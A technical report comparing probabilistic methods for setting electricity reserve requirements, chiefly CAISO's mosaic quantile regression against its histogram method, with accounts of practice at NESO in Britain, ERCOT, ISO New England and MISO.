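Jeong concluded that the two methods performed similarly and that neither was clearly better. The review recommended that CAISO consider returning to the histogram while it developed an improved method, because the histogram gave about the same protection and market participants could predict its requirements more easily.

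Coverage and average requirement can't rank the methods by themselves. Subtracting 143 MW from every histogram requirement would also have lowered the average to 1,367 MW, without any forecasting skill. Someone has to decide how many megawatts of requirement are worth one more miss, and the 97.5% target already implies an answer. The average pinball loss at that level works out as

0.025 × average requirement + share of misses × average size of a miss,

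minus a constant that is the same for both methods. For the mosaic over all hours, this gives 0.025 × 1,367 + 0.04 × 320 = 47 MW.

Over all hours the methods tie, although Jeong rounds coverage to whole percentages, which could move the gap by about 3 MW either way. In the evening, when ramps are steepest, the histogram is about 5 MW better, and rounding could not erase that lead. The histogram's advantage would probably be larger at prices like those of 2025. The weight of 0.025 assumes that a shortfall costs 40 times as much as capacity. If capacity costs 16 cents, the ratio in an ordinary hour is far higher, so the score should depend almost entirely on misses, and the histogram had fewer and smaller ones.

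### Five weekend observations

Jeong attributed the mosaic's weak results partly to small samples. For weekends, 180 days of data gave about 205 observations for each hour. A regression at the 97.5th percentile depends mainly on the highest 2.5% of observations, which is about 5 on weekends and 13 on weekdays. On weekends, the fourth regression therefore had to estimate three coefficients mainly from about five observations.

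Without the caps, requirements ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW, and about 0.8% exceeded 10,000 MW in either direction. The caps removed these absurd values, but they also limit the requirement on the riskiest days, when a method that uses the weather should set it highest. In 2025 they lowered the upward requirement in about 7% of fifteen-minute intervals.

### A disputed specification error

Jeong also reported a specification error in the first three regressions. They predict the change in a forecast, Y − X, from X, where X is the fifteen-minute forecast and Y is the five-minute one. Jeong argued that because X appears on both sides, the coefficient b describes how Y varies with X and does not measure the uncertainty. In a test on one day's data, b was exactly 1 lower than in a regression of Y on X.

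This objection looks mistaken. Once X is known, subtracting it from Y lowers every quantile of Y by X:

quantile of (Y − X) given X = (quantile of Y given X) − X.

If the 97.5th percentile of demand is 1.03 times the forecast, the 97.5th percentile of its error is 0.03 times the forecast. The coefficients differ by 1, but both regressions give the same requirement. Jeong's proposed remedy, using an earlier forecast as the input, would replace the newest information with older information. Jeong also found, correctly, that the histogram percentiles in the mosaic formula are constants that don't affect the result, so including them is harmless.

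### Significant coefficients and forecast skill

In the review, only 35% of the coefficients were statistically different from zero. For upward uncertainty, the share was about 20% in the fourth regression, which sets the requirement. Jeong read this as a sign that the mosaic variable has little connection with uncertainty.

Small samples weaken that reading, because a test with 5 or 13 observations in the tail will usually miss a real relationship. Each regression also includes both a variable and its square, which are highly correlated, so a test on either coefficient alone can fail to show an effect even if the two together predict well.

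Significant coefficients can also mislead. The solar coefficients had the highest share of significant results, over 90% in some hours near sunrise and sunset. *Mosaic Design Performance and Conceptual Framework* (Harvey, 2023), slides by a member of CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee, suggests that this may only reflect the seasons. For the hour ending at 19:00 on 15 June, the 180 days of data reach back to mid-December, when the sun has set by that hour. The solar coefficient can then be significant because dark evenings have no solar errors, which is of little help in telling one June evening from the next.

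Jeong's better evidence came from replacing the mosaic variable with random numbers. The average requirement for most hours of the day barely changed and stayed close to the histogram's. But averages by hour can hide useful variation. A method that sets a requirement of 1,000 MW on clear days and 2,000 MW on cloudy ones can have the same average as one that always sets 1,500 MW. Comparing the pinball loss of the mosaic and random-number versions on later days would test the variable directly.

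The low significance suggests that chance affects the coefficients a lot, and unstable coefficients make the requirement jump around. Harvey, too, found the results disappointing, since the size of wind and solar errors should depend on how much wind and sun is forecast. One of Harvey's explanations is that the mosaic variable adds up the extreme errors of demand, wind and solar as if they always happened together. The fourth regression can scale down a sum that is always too large by the same proportion, but it can't correct for days when the mix changes. Harvey still doubted that returning to the histogram would help much.

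### CAISO's reply

CAISO had based its original case on a simulation. Zhou (2022), in *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*, reported similar coverage, a lower average requirement and values closer to the actual uncertainty. Jeong points out that the data CAISO used to choose the method were wrong because the calculation subtracted the forecast for the wrong interval.

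In response to the review, CAISO kept the method but planned to change the samples. Motley (2024), in *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, told CAISO's board that the mosaic captured actual uncertainty better, particularly at critical times, and that its lower requirements reduced costs. Motley acknowledged that coverage was slightly below target and that the method performed worse on weekends than on weekdays. CAISO planned to stop separating weekends from weekdays. It also planned to take half of each sample from the days just before the forecast and half from the days that followed the same date a year earlier, so that fewer observations would come from the wrong season.

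The 2025 figures are the best available check on the result. The Department of Market Monitoring describes samples that by then covered all 180 days without a weekend split, so about 18 observations fall in the tail instead of 5 or 13.

| Fifteen-minute market, 2025 | Mosaic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Average upward requirement | 1,729 MW | 1,907 MW |
| Upward coverage (target 97.5%) | 96.7% | 97.4% |
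| Average downward requirement | 1,263 MW | 1,399 MW |
| Downward coverage (target 97.5%) | 96.7% | 97.6% |

The mosaic again had a lower requirement and more misses, and at least one coefficient was significant in only 31% of the final regressions. The Department of Market Monitoring judged the methods by coverage, requirement and significance, without the average size of the misses, which is needed to calculate the pinball loss. If misses were as large as in 2023, about 320 MW for the mosaic and 310 MW for the histogram, the pinball loss would be about 54 MW for the mosaic and 56 MW for the histogram. With the 2023 evening figures, the two would tie. The mosaic may therefore have improved slightly on the histogram, but this depends on the size of the misses. The worst misses can be very large, since the top 2.5% of upward errors in 2025 ranged from 2,400 MW to more than 6,400 MW.

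CAISO disagrees that one measure can settle such comparisons. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Requirement Performance*, Motley (2024) argued that no single observable metric captures accuracy, cost and reliability together, and proposed a combined score called Hscore. Motley also said that the mosaic consistently beat the histogram and simpler benchmarks. Steckel (2025), in *Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary*, describes Hscore as the average of 84 rescaled numbers. They come from three measures (coverage, requirement and the size of misses), each taken in two directions, for two parts of the day and seven balancing areas. A lower score is better.

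The pinball loss combines the same three measures, with weights that follow from the 97.5% target. Hscore rescales them and weights them equally, so its trade-off between a megawatt of requirement and a miss does not reflect the cost of either. Steckel lists pinball loss among the measures that CAISO could add.

In CAISO's *Comments on 11/4 call* (2024), the Western Power Trading Forum, an association of traders, made a related complaint, that coverage counts a 1,000 MW requirement as equally successful whether the actual need is 200 MW or 999 MW. It asked for figures on how far CAISO's purchases exceed or fall short of the need in each interval. PacifiCorp, a utility that was about to join the day-ahead market, asked for the size of the misses, which Steckel's later tests included.

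Errors in data and software have also affected the requirements. In CAISO's simulations of the day-ahead version, about half the input data was shifted by one hour, and Steckel reports that correcting the shift lowered the requirements. From 1 to 3 May 2026, a software defect distorted the ramping requirement and made the product's prices invalid, according to CAISO's *Market Update* (2026).

### A test that looks too far ahead

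In its hourly resource sufficiency evaluation, CAISO checks whether each balancing area has enough flexible capacity of its own, so that no area relies on its neighbours' reserves. If an area fails, CAISO limits its trade with the others, as Narasimhan (2025) explains in *2025 Q3 WEIM Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Report*. The requirement includes an allowance for uncertainty that should cover 95% of outcomes, upward and downward combined.

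In 2025 the mosaic allowance covered only 88% to 92%, depending on the area. The histogram would have covered 90% to 94%, so most of the shortfall was not due to the choice of method. It arose because CAISO fits both methods to forecast changes over 45 to 55 minutes, while coverage is evaluated over four quarter-hours, the last of which can be more than 100 minutes away. Coverage was reasonable for the first quarter-hour and fell towards the end of the hour.

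CAISO could fix this by fitting a separate model for each quarter-hour. In 2023, Jeong suggested a simpler method, a fixed allowance based on each area's demand, wind and solar, which areas could calculate in advance. For now the allowance is too small, so areas can pass the test with less flexibility than the 95% target implies.

### The day-ahead adjustment

CAISO uses the same method a day ahead in the residual unit commitment, which checks whether the auction has committed enough capacity. Before May 2026, staff dealt with forecast errors by raising the demand figure in this check. The increase reached 10,000 MW in September 2022 because staff added up the separate uncertainties (Bautista Alderete and Hundiwale, 2024, *RUC adjustments and their market implications*). The largest upward error in 2025 was 6,500 MW.

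Staff later switched to the mosaic method and chose a percentile each day. The Department of Market Monitoring had no record of these choices, so it inferred them from the size of the adjustments in 2025.

| Percentile | Share of days | Hours covered | Average adjustment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | 4% | About 16 | 2,732 MW | 98% |
| 75th | 11% | About 16 | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 50th | 19% | About 16 | 1,052 MW | 79% |
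| 50th | 13% | Morning and evening peaks | 1,538 MW | 81% |
| No adjustment | 52% | | | |

An adjustment at the 50th percentile should cover half the errors, but it covered about 80%, because the regression predicts the largest of the four quarter-hour errors in each hour while coverage counts every quarter-hour. The median error in 2025 was about −150 MW, while the Department's replication of the 50th percentile averaged about 700 MW.

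The problem with the 97.5th percentile is different: too few observations fall in the tail. Each day gives one observation per hour, so a 180-day sample has only 4 or 5 tail observations for each hour, and only 1% of the coefficients were significant. For imbalance reserves, Steckel recommended cutting the sample to 150 days, which would leave about 4.

### What the adjustments imply for imbalance reserves

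Imbalance reserves, which CAISO has bought in the day-ahead auction since 1 May 2026, cover the same errors. CAISO designed them to reach the 97.5th percentile of upward uncertainty and the 2.5th of downward uncertainty in every hour, according to its answers published by ESIG (2024), an association of grid experts. It started at the 90th percentile instead and will assess whether to move to the 97.5th.

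The Department of Market Monitoring argues that CAISO may be willing to pay far too much in most hours. When staff made the decision themselves, they chose the 97.5th percentile on only 4% of days and nothing extra on 52%. Under the earlier reserve rule, staff were acting as if a shortfall cost 40 times as much as reserve on the 4% of days and twice as much on the 52%.

But staff adjusted only for the capacity they lacked, which could be less than the full uncertainty they faced. On a mild spring day, the stations already running may have 3,000 MW to spare, so staff need no adjustment even if the 97.5th percentile of the error is 2,500 MW. Requiring 2,500 MW of imbalance reserves in that day's auction would mean buying, at a low price, capacity that was available anyway. Most of the waste would come on days when meeting the full requirement means starting extra stations.

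Harvey (2024), in *Mosaic Metrics Discussion*, proposed a way to measure this for the old adjustments. The benefit is the value of the shortfall that only the extra capacity could cover, minus the cost of that capacity. Suppose CAISO covers 2,000 MW of uncertainty and pays for 500 MW of it. An error of 1,800 MW uses 300 MW of the paid capacity, which at $1,000 per MWh is worth $300,000 an hour. An error of 1,400 MW uses none of it, so the payment is wasted.

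For imbalance reserves, Harvey suggested a simpler version that counts all the reserve used, regardless of what would have been available without it, but this is too generous. If 2,000 MW of reserve costs $5 per MW, or $10,000 an hour, an error of 10 MW at $1,000 per MWh appears to justify the whole purchase.

### The first three months

Results from the new market so far cover May to July 2026. CAISO's own area accounted for about 70% of the imbalance reserve requirements, and PacifiCorp's two areas for the rest. Requirements were highest around sunrise and sunset. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, gives these figures:

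- Imbalance reserves cost $10.6m in total, $7.9m of it for upward capacity.
- Prices were below $5 per MWh in most hours in all three areas.
- Gas stations provided 58% of the upward reserves, and wind and solar farms about 75% of the downward reserves.
- Staff made no adjustments to the residual unit commitment in May and adjusted on only two days in June. In July the adjustments averaged 125 MW, against 835 MW in July 2025.

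CAISO's *Energy Market Observations Report* (2026) also describes the prices as moderate, though upward prices in PacifiCorp West sometimes jumped as high as $55.

The adjustments are smaller partly because the new procedure automatically subtracts the imbalance reserves that CAISO has already bought. The residual unit commitment still procured about as much upward capacity, averaging about 1,550 MW compared with 1,470 MW in the same months of 2025, although the 2026 figure includes PacifiCorp's small share.

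Costs are also hard to compare. Hildebrandt puts the cost of residual unit commitment at $10.3m a month, close to the $10.6m of a year earlier. But under the old rules, CAISO paid for only about 2% of that capacity because most stations had to offer it for free. Although most of the new cost is money actually paid, it comes from a change in the payment rules and is unrelated to forecasting.

Hildebrandt reports quantities and prices but not how often the requirement covered the actual error. The data cover only three summer months, so they can't show what the reserves are worth on a bad winter evening. There is no run of the same days without the reserves, so any saving from better-placed capacity is unmeasured.

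### Regulation, stressed days and rooftop solar

Matsunobu's *Adapting Probabilistic Forecasts Based on Conditions* describes how CAISO's three main requirements cover successive stages of the market. Imbalance reserves cover the step from the day-ahead market to the fifteen-minute market, and flexible ramping covers the step from there to the five-minute market. After the five-minute market has set output, regulation covers the remaining gap between the last forecast and actual net load. CAISO calculates the first two requirements with the mosaic method and the regulation requirement with a combination of methods.

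The method for setting regulation still resembles the old histogram method. Once a month, CAISO calculates a requirement for each hour of the day from what it needed in the same period a year earlier and in the previous month. Staff can raise the requirement when they expect net load to vary more. In 2025 the requirements averaged 470 MW upward and 960 MW downward. Webb warns in a CAISO presentation, *Uses of Probabilistic Renewable Forecasting*, that setting regulation by percentile can mean buying more than some hours need. CAISO does not use probabilities of this kind to set operating reserve, which covers failures of power stations and lines. The day-ahead requirement is typically the largest of 6.3% of forecast demand, the most severe single failure and 10% of forecast solar output, so it depends on the forecasts but not on their uncertainty.

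Control-room staff also use confidence bands directly. Webb says that on days when supply is tight, they compare the range of possible wind and solar output with available capacity to judge whether supply is sufficient and how to run the batteries. The range is particularly useful for deciding when to run batteries, because a battery that discharges at 17:00 to cover a small shortfall may be empty at 20:00, when solar output is gone.

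Rooftop solar enters these calculations through demand, as it does in Britain, so errors in forecasting clouds over rooftops become part of the demand error. The demand regression in the mosaic method has only the demand forecast as input, so it gives the same result for a cloudy afternoon and a cool, clear one with the same forecast demand. The solar regression gives some indication of cloud over rooftops, since clouds sometimes cover both the rooftops and the large plants, but many rooftops are near the coast and most of the large plants are inland.

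## Records of systems in use: Britain, Texas, New England and the Midwest

CAISO's market monitor still calculates what the old ramping rule would have required, so anyone can compare the old and new methods on the same hours. Operators elsewhere have also begun to use probabilities in reserve and staffing decisions, but have published much less about the results.

### Britain: a reserve requirement for every half-hour

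Until recently, Britain's grid operator reviewed its reserve levels twice a year. Staff used past errors to set levels for each time of day and week, then adjusted them for forecast wind and solar output. In 2021 the operator, now NESO, hired the consultancy Smith Institute to test a method called dynamic reserve setting, which recalculates the requirement every day.

Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, describe the trial. For each half-hour from January 2018 to September 2021, they calculated how much worse the balance of supply and demand turned out than forecast. This total error adds up five parts:

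- conventional stations having less room to raise output than expected
- wind farms producing less than forecast
- cables to other countries importing less than forecast
- demand exceeding its forecast
- an error in the reserve kept to support frequency response.

They left out power stations whose output the operator itself had changed through trades, so that deliberate decisions didn't count as errors.

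Boosted trees then predict the 99.7% quantile of the total error from the forecast wind speed, how much it varies across the country, expected wind and solar output, recent demand and the calendar. There are 24 models, one for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours. All must run by 11:00 to cover the day that starts at 05:00 the next morning, so the team excluded any input that arrives later.

In one test, the average recommendation was 3,958 MW four hours ahead and 5,146 MW a day ahead. The difference helps explain why NESO wanted to move its reserve auction from the morning to the afternoon.

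The target is to run short in 1 in 365 half-hours, or about 48 a year. Under the earlier reserve rule, this target is right if a megawatt-hour of shortfall costs 365 times as much as a megawatt of reserve. California's 97.5% implies a ratio of 40. However, the operator defines its acceptable risk by events, which can last several half-hours, so Evans and colleagues left the final choice of quantile to the operator.

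Engineers who use the recommended reserve figure also need to know how it was calculated. The old method divided reserve into fixed "pots" for wind, solar and so on. The new method shows how many megawatts each input contributes. For 18:30 on 2 June 2021, it started from a baseline of 3,553 MW and recommended 3,995 MW. Expected output from small wind farms on local networks added 473 MW, and the time of day subtracted 114 MW.

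### What the British trial measured

Evans and colleagues compared the four-hour-ahead model with the operator's records.

| | Existing method | Dynamic method |
|---|---|---|
| Average reserve | 3,536 MW | 3,546 MW |
| Half-hours with too little reserve | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall | 744 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |

On these figures, the dynamic method did not reduce the amount of reserve, but allocated it much better. The comparison isn't like for like, however, because the team had changed the definition of the error. The test data included ten of the existing method's 20 worst periods, and the dynamic method fell short in only one of them, by 16 MW. But the "actual" error in those periods was very different under the new definition, so this is weak evidence of how well the new method would have performed.

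The team also chose the test days at random from the whole period, so the model had been trained on days just before and after them. The operator didn't have that advantage when it set its reserve levels.

Kalair's (2024) follow-up report, which has the same main title, *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, says that the trial showed a saving of around 300 MW per half-hour compared with the operator's "current static model". That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the dynamic method held 10 MW more. The most likely explanation is that the 300 MW is a saving against a constant requirement, since Kalair's tests use an "equivalent static model" for comparison. If so, it doesn't measure how much the dynamic method would have reduced the reserve held by the control room.

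Kalair's own tests were stricter because they used only past data to predict later periods. Six hours ahead, the dynamic model saved 266 MW compared with the static one but fell short in 0.6% of half-hours, twice the target. The model that runs at 11:00 the day before saved 541 MW but fell short in 1.1% of half-hours, or about 190 a year against a target of about 50. Some of the saving may therefore come from taking more risk than intended, and raising the quantile to meet the target would reduce it.

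The follow-up also tested which new data would help. Better single-value solar forecasts from the organisation Open Climate Fix made little difference. Adding its probabilistic solar forecasts increased the savings of both models but slightly raised the risk. This is one of the few direct tests of what a probabilistic forecast adds to a reserve calculation. But even perfect knowledge of solar output raised the six-hour-ahead saving only from 266 to 330 MW. Kalair expects better wind forecasts to help more, because wind inputs were among the most important in several models.

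The models were also somewhat unstable. Adding or removing candidate inputs could significantly change the final model, and some manual settings led to poor risk performance.

### Estimated savings and measured savings

NESO's draft forecasting strategy of November 2025 gives larger figures. It estimates that dynamic reserve setting could cut average reserve by 400 MW, save £2.5m a month and reduce the number of half-hours that need expensive last-minute purchases. If the whole saving came from holding less reserve, it would be about £8.60 per megawatt per hour. These are projections, and the draft described the method as still being brought into operation.

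NESO's documents don't make clear whether dynamic reserve setting is now live. The project page for a regional version says that the national model "has delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" compared with the previous method, which implies that NESO has been using it. But the page gives no dates, costs or shortfall rates. In May 2026, NESO reported to its regulator that it had saved £514m in balancing costs between April 2025 and February 2026. It attributed the savings to trading, network services, lower inertia requirements and two other schemes, but did not list dynamic reserve setting.

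The final strategy came out on 25 March 2026. According to NESO, the main additions were a delivery plan and a commitment to review the strategy every year. Besides publishing probabilistic forecasts, NESO plans to consult over the following year on its forecasts of network constraints and voltage, and on the industry rules for forecast data.

### Regional reserve and four wind scenarios

A national requirement can be met with reserve in the wrong place, as in the earlier example where the line to the south was full. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* describes a £700,000 project, run from September 2024 to January 2026, to build a separate model for each region. NESO expects the regional models to help it avoid paying for reserve that constraints make unreachable, and to let errors in neighbouring regions offset each other.

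Because errors in different regions partly offset each other, separate regional requirements, like the separate quantiles in earlier examples, add up to more than the combined error needs. Regional reserve saves money only if NESO can work out how much of this excess it can avoid by sharing reserve over the lines between regions.

According to the project's latest progress notes, the team had cleaned the data and chosen the inputs but had not yet trained the models. National conditions remained strong predictors of regional needs, along with local demand forecasts, small-scale wind forecasts and air temperature. NESO now lists the project as complete, but it is unclear whether the control room uses the results.

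The four wind scenarios mentioned in the first section are at an earlier stage. NESO presents them as an example of what it wants to develop between 2027 and 2030. Forecasting staff would choose them using both modelling and judgement. Each would need matching forecasts for individual wind and solar sites and for local demand, so that planners could calculate flows on particular lines.

A drawback of picking the highest and lowest peaks is that their probability depends on the number of scenarios. The actual peak exceeds the highest scenario about 2% of the time in a calibrated ensemble of 50, but only about 0.1% of the time in one of 1,000. A planner who prepared for the highest scenario would therefore become more cautious just because the set was larger. Choosing scenarios at fixed quantiles of the peak would avoid this.

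### Texas: a week of simulated shortages

Texas rules required a probability distribution for wind by 2015. Mago (2023), in *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*, reported that the grid operator received probabilistic forecasts for the next six hours but had not yet used them in a meaningful way. ERCOT instead set its reserves from past errors in its net load forecasts, using forecasts made 30 minutes ahead for its ten-minute reserve and six hours ahead for non-spinning reserve. It added an allowance for new wind and solar farms and used a higher percentile of the errors when net load was likely to rise fast.

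Two years later, ERCOT had a tool that simulates the next 168 hours. Khan (2025), in *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*, sets out how the tool, called PCAT, works:

1. For each hour, PCAT takes the central forecasts of demand, wind and solar and a standard deviation for each. Wind and solar vendors supply two quantiles, the median and the value that output should exceed 80% of the time. In a bell curve, these are 0.84 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 1,680 MW means a standard deviation of 2,000 MW.
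2. It collects forecasts and outcomes from the past three years, within 30 days either side of today's date, and turns each error into a z-score by dividing it by the standard deviation forecast at the time. Recent years count for more.
3. It adjusts about 180 of these past days for today's wind and solar capacity and demand, groups them by the shape of their net load, and keeps the 90 most similar to the day ahead. It does this separately for each of the seven days.
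4. It draws z-scores for demand, wind and solar from the past days and applies them to the current forecast, as central forecast + z × standard deviation.
5. It repeats the draw many times to get a distribution of net load for each hour.

PCAT uses the z-scores to apply old errors to new conditions. An error that was large for a calm day becomes even larger when the vendors say the coming day is uncertain. One draw for one hour might look like this.

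| | Central forecast (MW) | Standard deviation (MW) | z-score drawn | Simulated (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 60,000 | 1,500 | +1.0 | 61,500 |
| Wind | 12,000 | 2,000 | −1.5 | 9,000 |
| Solar | 5,000 | 1,000 | +0.5 | 5,500 |
| Net load | 43,000 | | | 47,000 |

PCAT also simulates forced outages (unplanned breakdowns of power stations). From the surrounding three months of each of the past three years, it selects the days when total outages at the same hour were within 1,250 MW of today's. If that leaves fewer than 90 days, it loosens the limit. It then picks one of those days at random and uses either that day's outages or those already known for the coming week, whichever is larger.

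Suppose ERCOT has 52,000 MW of other capacity, known outages are 4,000 MW and the draw gives total outages of 6,000 MW. Available capacity is then 46,000 MW, 1,000 MW less than the simulated net load. If 30 of 1,000 draws end in a shortage, the chance of a shortage in that hour is 3%.

Taking the larger of the two outage figures may not be cautious enough. When ERCOT simulated 2024, actual outages fell at around the 62nd percentile of those simulated several days ahead. They should fall near the 50th if the simulation is unbiased, so PCAT seems to underestimate outages at that lead time.

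ERCOT planned to choose similar days separately for demand, wind and solar. That would find closer matches for each but could lose the connection between them. If a cold front made demand higher and solar output lower than forecast on the same past day, both errors should appear in the same draw.

### What Texas operators do with the numbers

By June 2025, PCAT was running in ERCOT's production systems, and a visual dashboard was in progress. The next steps Khan listed included deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Until ERCOT does that, staff can weigh a 3% chance of shortage, but it doesn't trigger any particular action.

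ERCOT's *Reliability Risk Desk* (2026), the control-room procedure in force since 30 January, covers only the next six hours and does not refer to the 168-hour tool. The person on duty estimates how far demand could exceed its forecast and how far wind and solar could fall below theirs, then checks whether the stations already running would still be enough. Staff choose these margins themselves, using smaller ones when uncertainty looks average for the hour and month and larger ones when conditions look volatile.

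What they do about a shortage depends on how far away it is:

- **Four to six hours ahead.** They ask the companies that schedule wind farms to correct plans with large errors, and consider overriding the wind or solar forecast or switching to another demand model.
- **One to three hours ahead.** If the shortage persists and imports can't cover it, they first check that the margins they chose are reasonable. They may then warn the market that reserves are running low, or discuss with the shift supervisor whether to order more stations to start.

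The forecast affects the Texas grid through one person's judgement of how uncertain the evening looks. This lets experienced staff use information that a model lacks, but two people on different shifts could respond differently to the same forecast. It also makes the quality of the forecast distribution less important than whether staff notice and trust it.

The January revision added solar forecasts to the procedure. ERCOT already had 30.6 GW of solar in June 2025, so a steep evening drop in solar output had been an ordinary risk for some time.

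### New England: 1,000 scenarios, with the capacity tool still to come

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, had about 8,500 MW of rooftop and other small solar in 2026, compared with about 1,000 MW of large solar plants and 2,400 MW of wind. The small panels reduce demand on the grid. On 20 April 2025 midday demand fell to 5,318 MW, less than the capacity of those panels, so an error in forecasting cloud cover could have changed the power needed from the grid by a large percentage.

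The operator has made single-value forecasts for more than 20 years and probabilistic forecasts for about one year. *Probabilistic Applications in ISO-NE Operations* (Lutenegger, 2026) describes the design of the probabilistic forecasts as of June. The solar models use the weather from each member of the American weather ensemble, and the demand models then use that weather and the resulting solar output. A copula links demand, wind and solar to produce 1,000 scenarios for each hour of the next seven days.

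The weather in each scenario will also drive the models of imports and power station failures. The Texas design matches past outages to the season, the hour and the current outage level, but not to the weather in the draw. The difference can be large, because the same cold spell can reduce imports and make stations fail.

| Stage in June 2026 | Parts |
|---|---|
| In hand | Demand distributions, wind and solar scenarios, the copula, a way to trace each scenario to its source |
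| In development or design | Seven-day capacity margin, imports, forced outages, station capability, validation |
| Planned | Gas supply risk, fuel limits, battery charge, regional risk |

The part that would estimate an operator's chance of a shortage is therefore unfinished, and staff still rely on one-off tools that use single-value forecasts. Including battery charge will also require scenarios that are consistent from hour to hour.

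Lutenegger lists three later uses: judging requests to take stations or lines out of service by how much risk they add, varying reserve requirements in real time with the level of uncertainty, and managing high local voltages. At present, high local voltages can lead the operator to start extra stations using a rule based on demand.

### The Midwest: uncertainty as a market input

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has automated more of the decision. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes machine-learning models that forecast "net uncertainty", which combines errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts with station outages, changes in imports and exports, and limits on the network. MISO uses the forecast to set reserve requirements in its day-ahead and real-time markets, which then select the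 cheapest stations that can meet them.

Adding up separate extremes was one of the objections to California's mosaic variable, and forecasting the combined uncertainty directly avoids this. But a single number is harder to explain when it is wrong. If the requirement jumps, staff can't tell whether the model is forecasting a wind shortfall or a transmission problem unless another tool breaks the requirement down, as Britain's does.

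MISO first applied the method to a product called Short-Term Reserve and is now extending it to regulation and ramping. Ghesmati and colleagues report that Short-Term Reserve has improved staff awareness, made the choice of stations more efficient and increased reliability, but their summary gives no figures for these gains.

### Who decides, and what the operators have published

| Operator | What it forecasts | Who turns it into a decision | Published results |
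|---|---|---|---|
| NESO, Britain | Quantile of total error, up to a day ahead | NESO sets the risk level; a model recommends the reserve | Tests on past data; estimated savings |
| ERCOT, Texas | Distribution of spare capacity, 168 hours ahead | Control-room staff | A check of simulated outages against 2024 |
| ISO New England | 1,000 scenarios, seven days ahead | Not yet part of routine decisions | None so far; validation still in design |
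| MISO, Midwest | Combined uncertainty, day-ahead and real-time | Reserve requirements inside the market | General statements of benefit |

None of the four appears to have published a comparison of costs and shortages before and after the change. The closest is the California market monitor's work, which covers requirements and coverage rather than total cost.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is hard

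In Britain, the expected saving from dynamic reserve setting is too small to show up in a comparison of balancing costs in the years before and after its introduction. The method should save about £30m a year if the estimate is right, but NESO's balancing costs rose by about £380m (14%) in 2025–26, to £3,093m. Bottlenecks on the network caused most of the rise, and they have little to do with reserve. NESO also calculates that outages of voltage equipment added £133m in eleven months.

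The rules also keep changing. NESO opened its Quick Reserve product to more suppliers in September 2025, moved the main reserve auction in October and launched Slow Reserve in March 2026. From 17 June 2026, it bought 200 to 400 MW more of a fast frequency service after finding that unexplained changes in output were pushing the frequency outside its normal range. The top of that range equals the estimated 400 MW saving in reserve. The frequency service and reserve are separate products, but batteries can often supply either, so buying more of one can raise the price of the other.

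Capacity changes too. Texas had about 16.8 GW of solar in May 2023 and 30.6 GW in June 2025, an increase of 82%. Even with a better method, the operator could easily have held more reserve at the end of that period than at the start. Gas-fired power stations provide some of the reserve, so a fall in the gas price would also look like a saving from better forecasts.

NESO notes that its forecast errors are hard to compare over time because some years have more fronts and thunderstorms than others. Its official wind score is still judged against the average of the previous five years, so an unusually settled year counts as an improvement. In its draft strategy, NESO argues that comparison with a good commercial forecast for the same days is more meaningful.

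Reliability takes even longer to measure. At NESO's target, about 50 half-hours a year should run short, but these come in clusters. If a typical cluster lasts five half-hours, there are about ten clusters a year. The count would often be seven or thirteen by chance alone, so comparing one year before the change with one year after could miss even a doubling of the risk.

Operators can avoid much of this by estimating what would have happened without the new method. NESO did so for its £514m savings figure, mostly by pricing the equivalent actions in its real-time balancing market. But the result depends on what staff would actually have done. Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance* (2026), the energy regulator's review of the year, found "limited evidence to fully support the savings". That judgement covers balancing costs as a whole, not dynamic reserve setting in particular,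 for which NESO made no claim in that report.

A more reliable way to compare the methods is to keep running the old one in the background. NESO intends to do this for its forecasting models where practical, and the same could work for reserve. Each day would then have two reserve requirements for the same weather and the same fleet, and the operator could count the half-hours in which each would have fallen short.

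This comparison measures reserve volumes and shortfalls well, but not savings. Suppose the old method requires 3,500 MW and the new one 3,100 MW. The saving is what the last 400 MW would have cost, which has to be estimated because the operator never bought it. The operator could rerun the auction with the higher requirement and the actual bids, though suppliers might have bid differently if they had expected it to buy more. Control-room staff might also have bought more on the day to make up for a low requirement.

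An experiment could include those reactions. Each morning the operator would choose at random which of the two methods sets the day's reserve, then compare their costs over a year. Each method would be used on about 180 days, and weather, fuel prices and new wind farms would affect both roughly equally. A saving of £2.5m a month is about £80,000 a day, so whether the experiment could detect it depends on how much reserve costs vary from day to day. A year would still contain too few serious shortages to show which method is safer.

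## Surveys and experiments with the people who use forecasts

In Texas, a forecast changes what the grid operator does only if the person on duty notices and trusts it. Researchers have surveyed operators and traders about their use of forecasts and have run two online trading games. The evidence is limited. Most of it comes from the wind forecasting programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the participants were mainly volunteers interested in forecasting.

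### How many people use probabilities

In 2011 the equipment maker Alstom led a study for the US Department of Energy that covered 33 grid operators in 18 countries. Only 25% of them rated probabilistic forecasts as highly important, the lowest share for any forecasting product, as Möhrlen reports in *Applications and Value of Uncertainty Forecasts* (2017).

The IEA group interviewed people across the power industry in the first half of 2016, in person or in writing. It asked what kind of business they ran, which forecasts they used, what they knew about probabilistic forecasts and what kept them from using them. In the first results, published in IEA Wind's *Some preliminary results from the first interviews* (2016), 98% of respondents used several forecasts and 60% knew of probabilistic products, but fewer than 10% used them.

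A year later Möhrlen reported higher figures, from 30 participants plus another 11. About 70% knew something about probabilistic forecasts and 25% used them. Those using them were in countries with a renewable share above 30% and on island grids, where forecast errors are large relative to the system. But 25% of 41 is only about ten organisations, so the increase may just reflect who joined later.

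*Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts* (Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues, 2017) used the interviews in a review of industry practice and found that point forecasts still dominated. Wind farm owners commonly scaled a point forecast and arranged backup for uncertain periods. This made them less likely to promise too much power but reduced their income. A few grid operators were exceptions, including Spain's, which used a probabilistic method to set one type of reserve.

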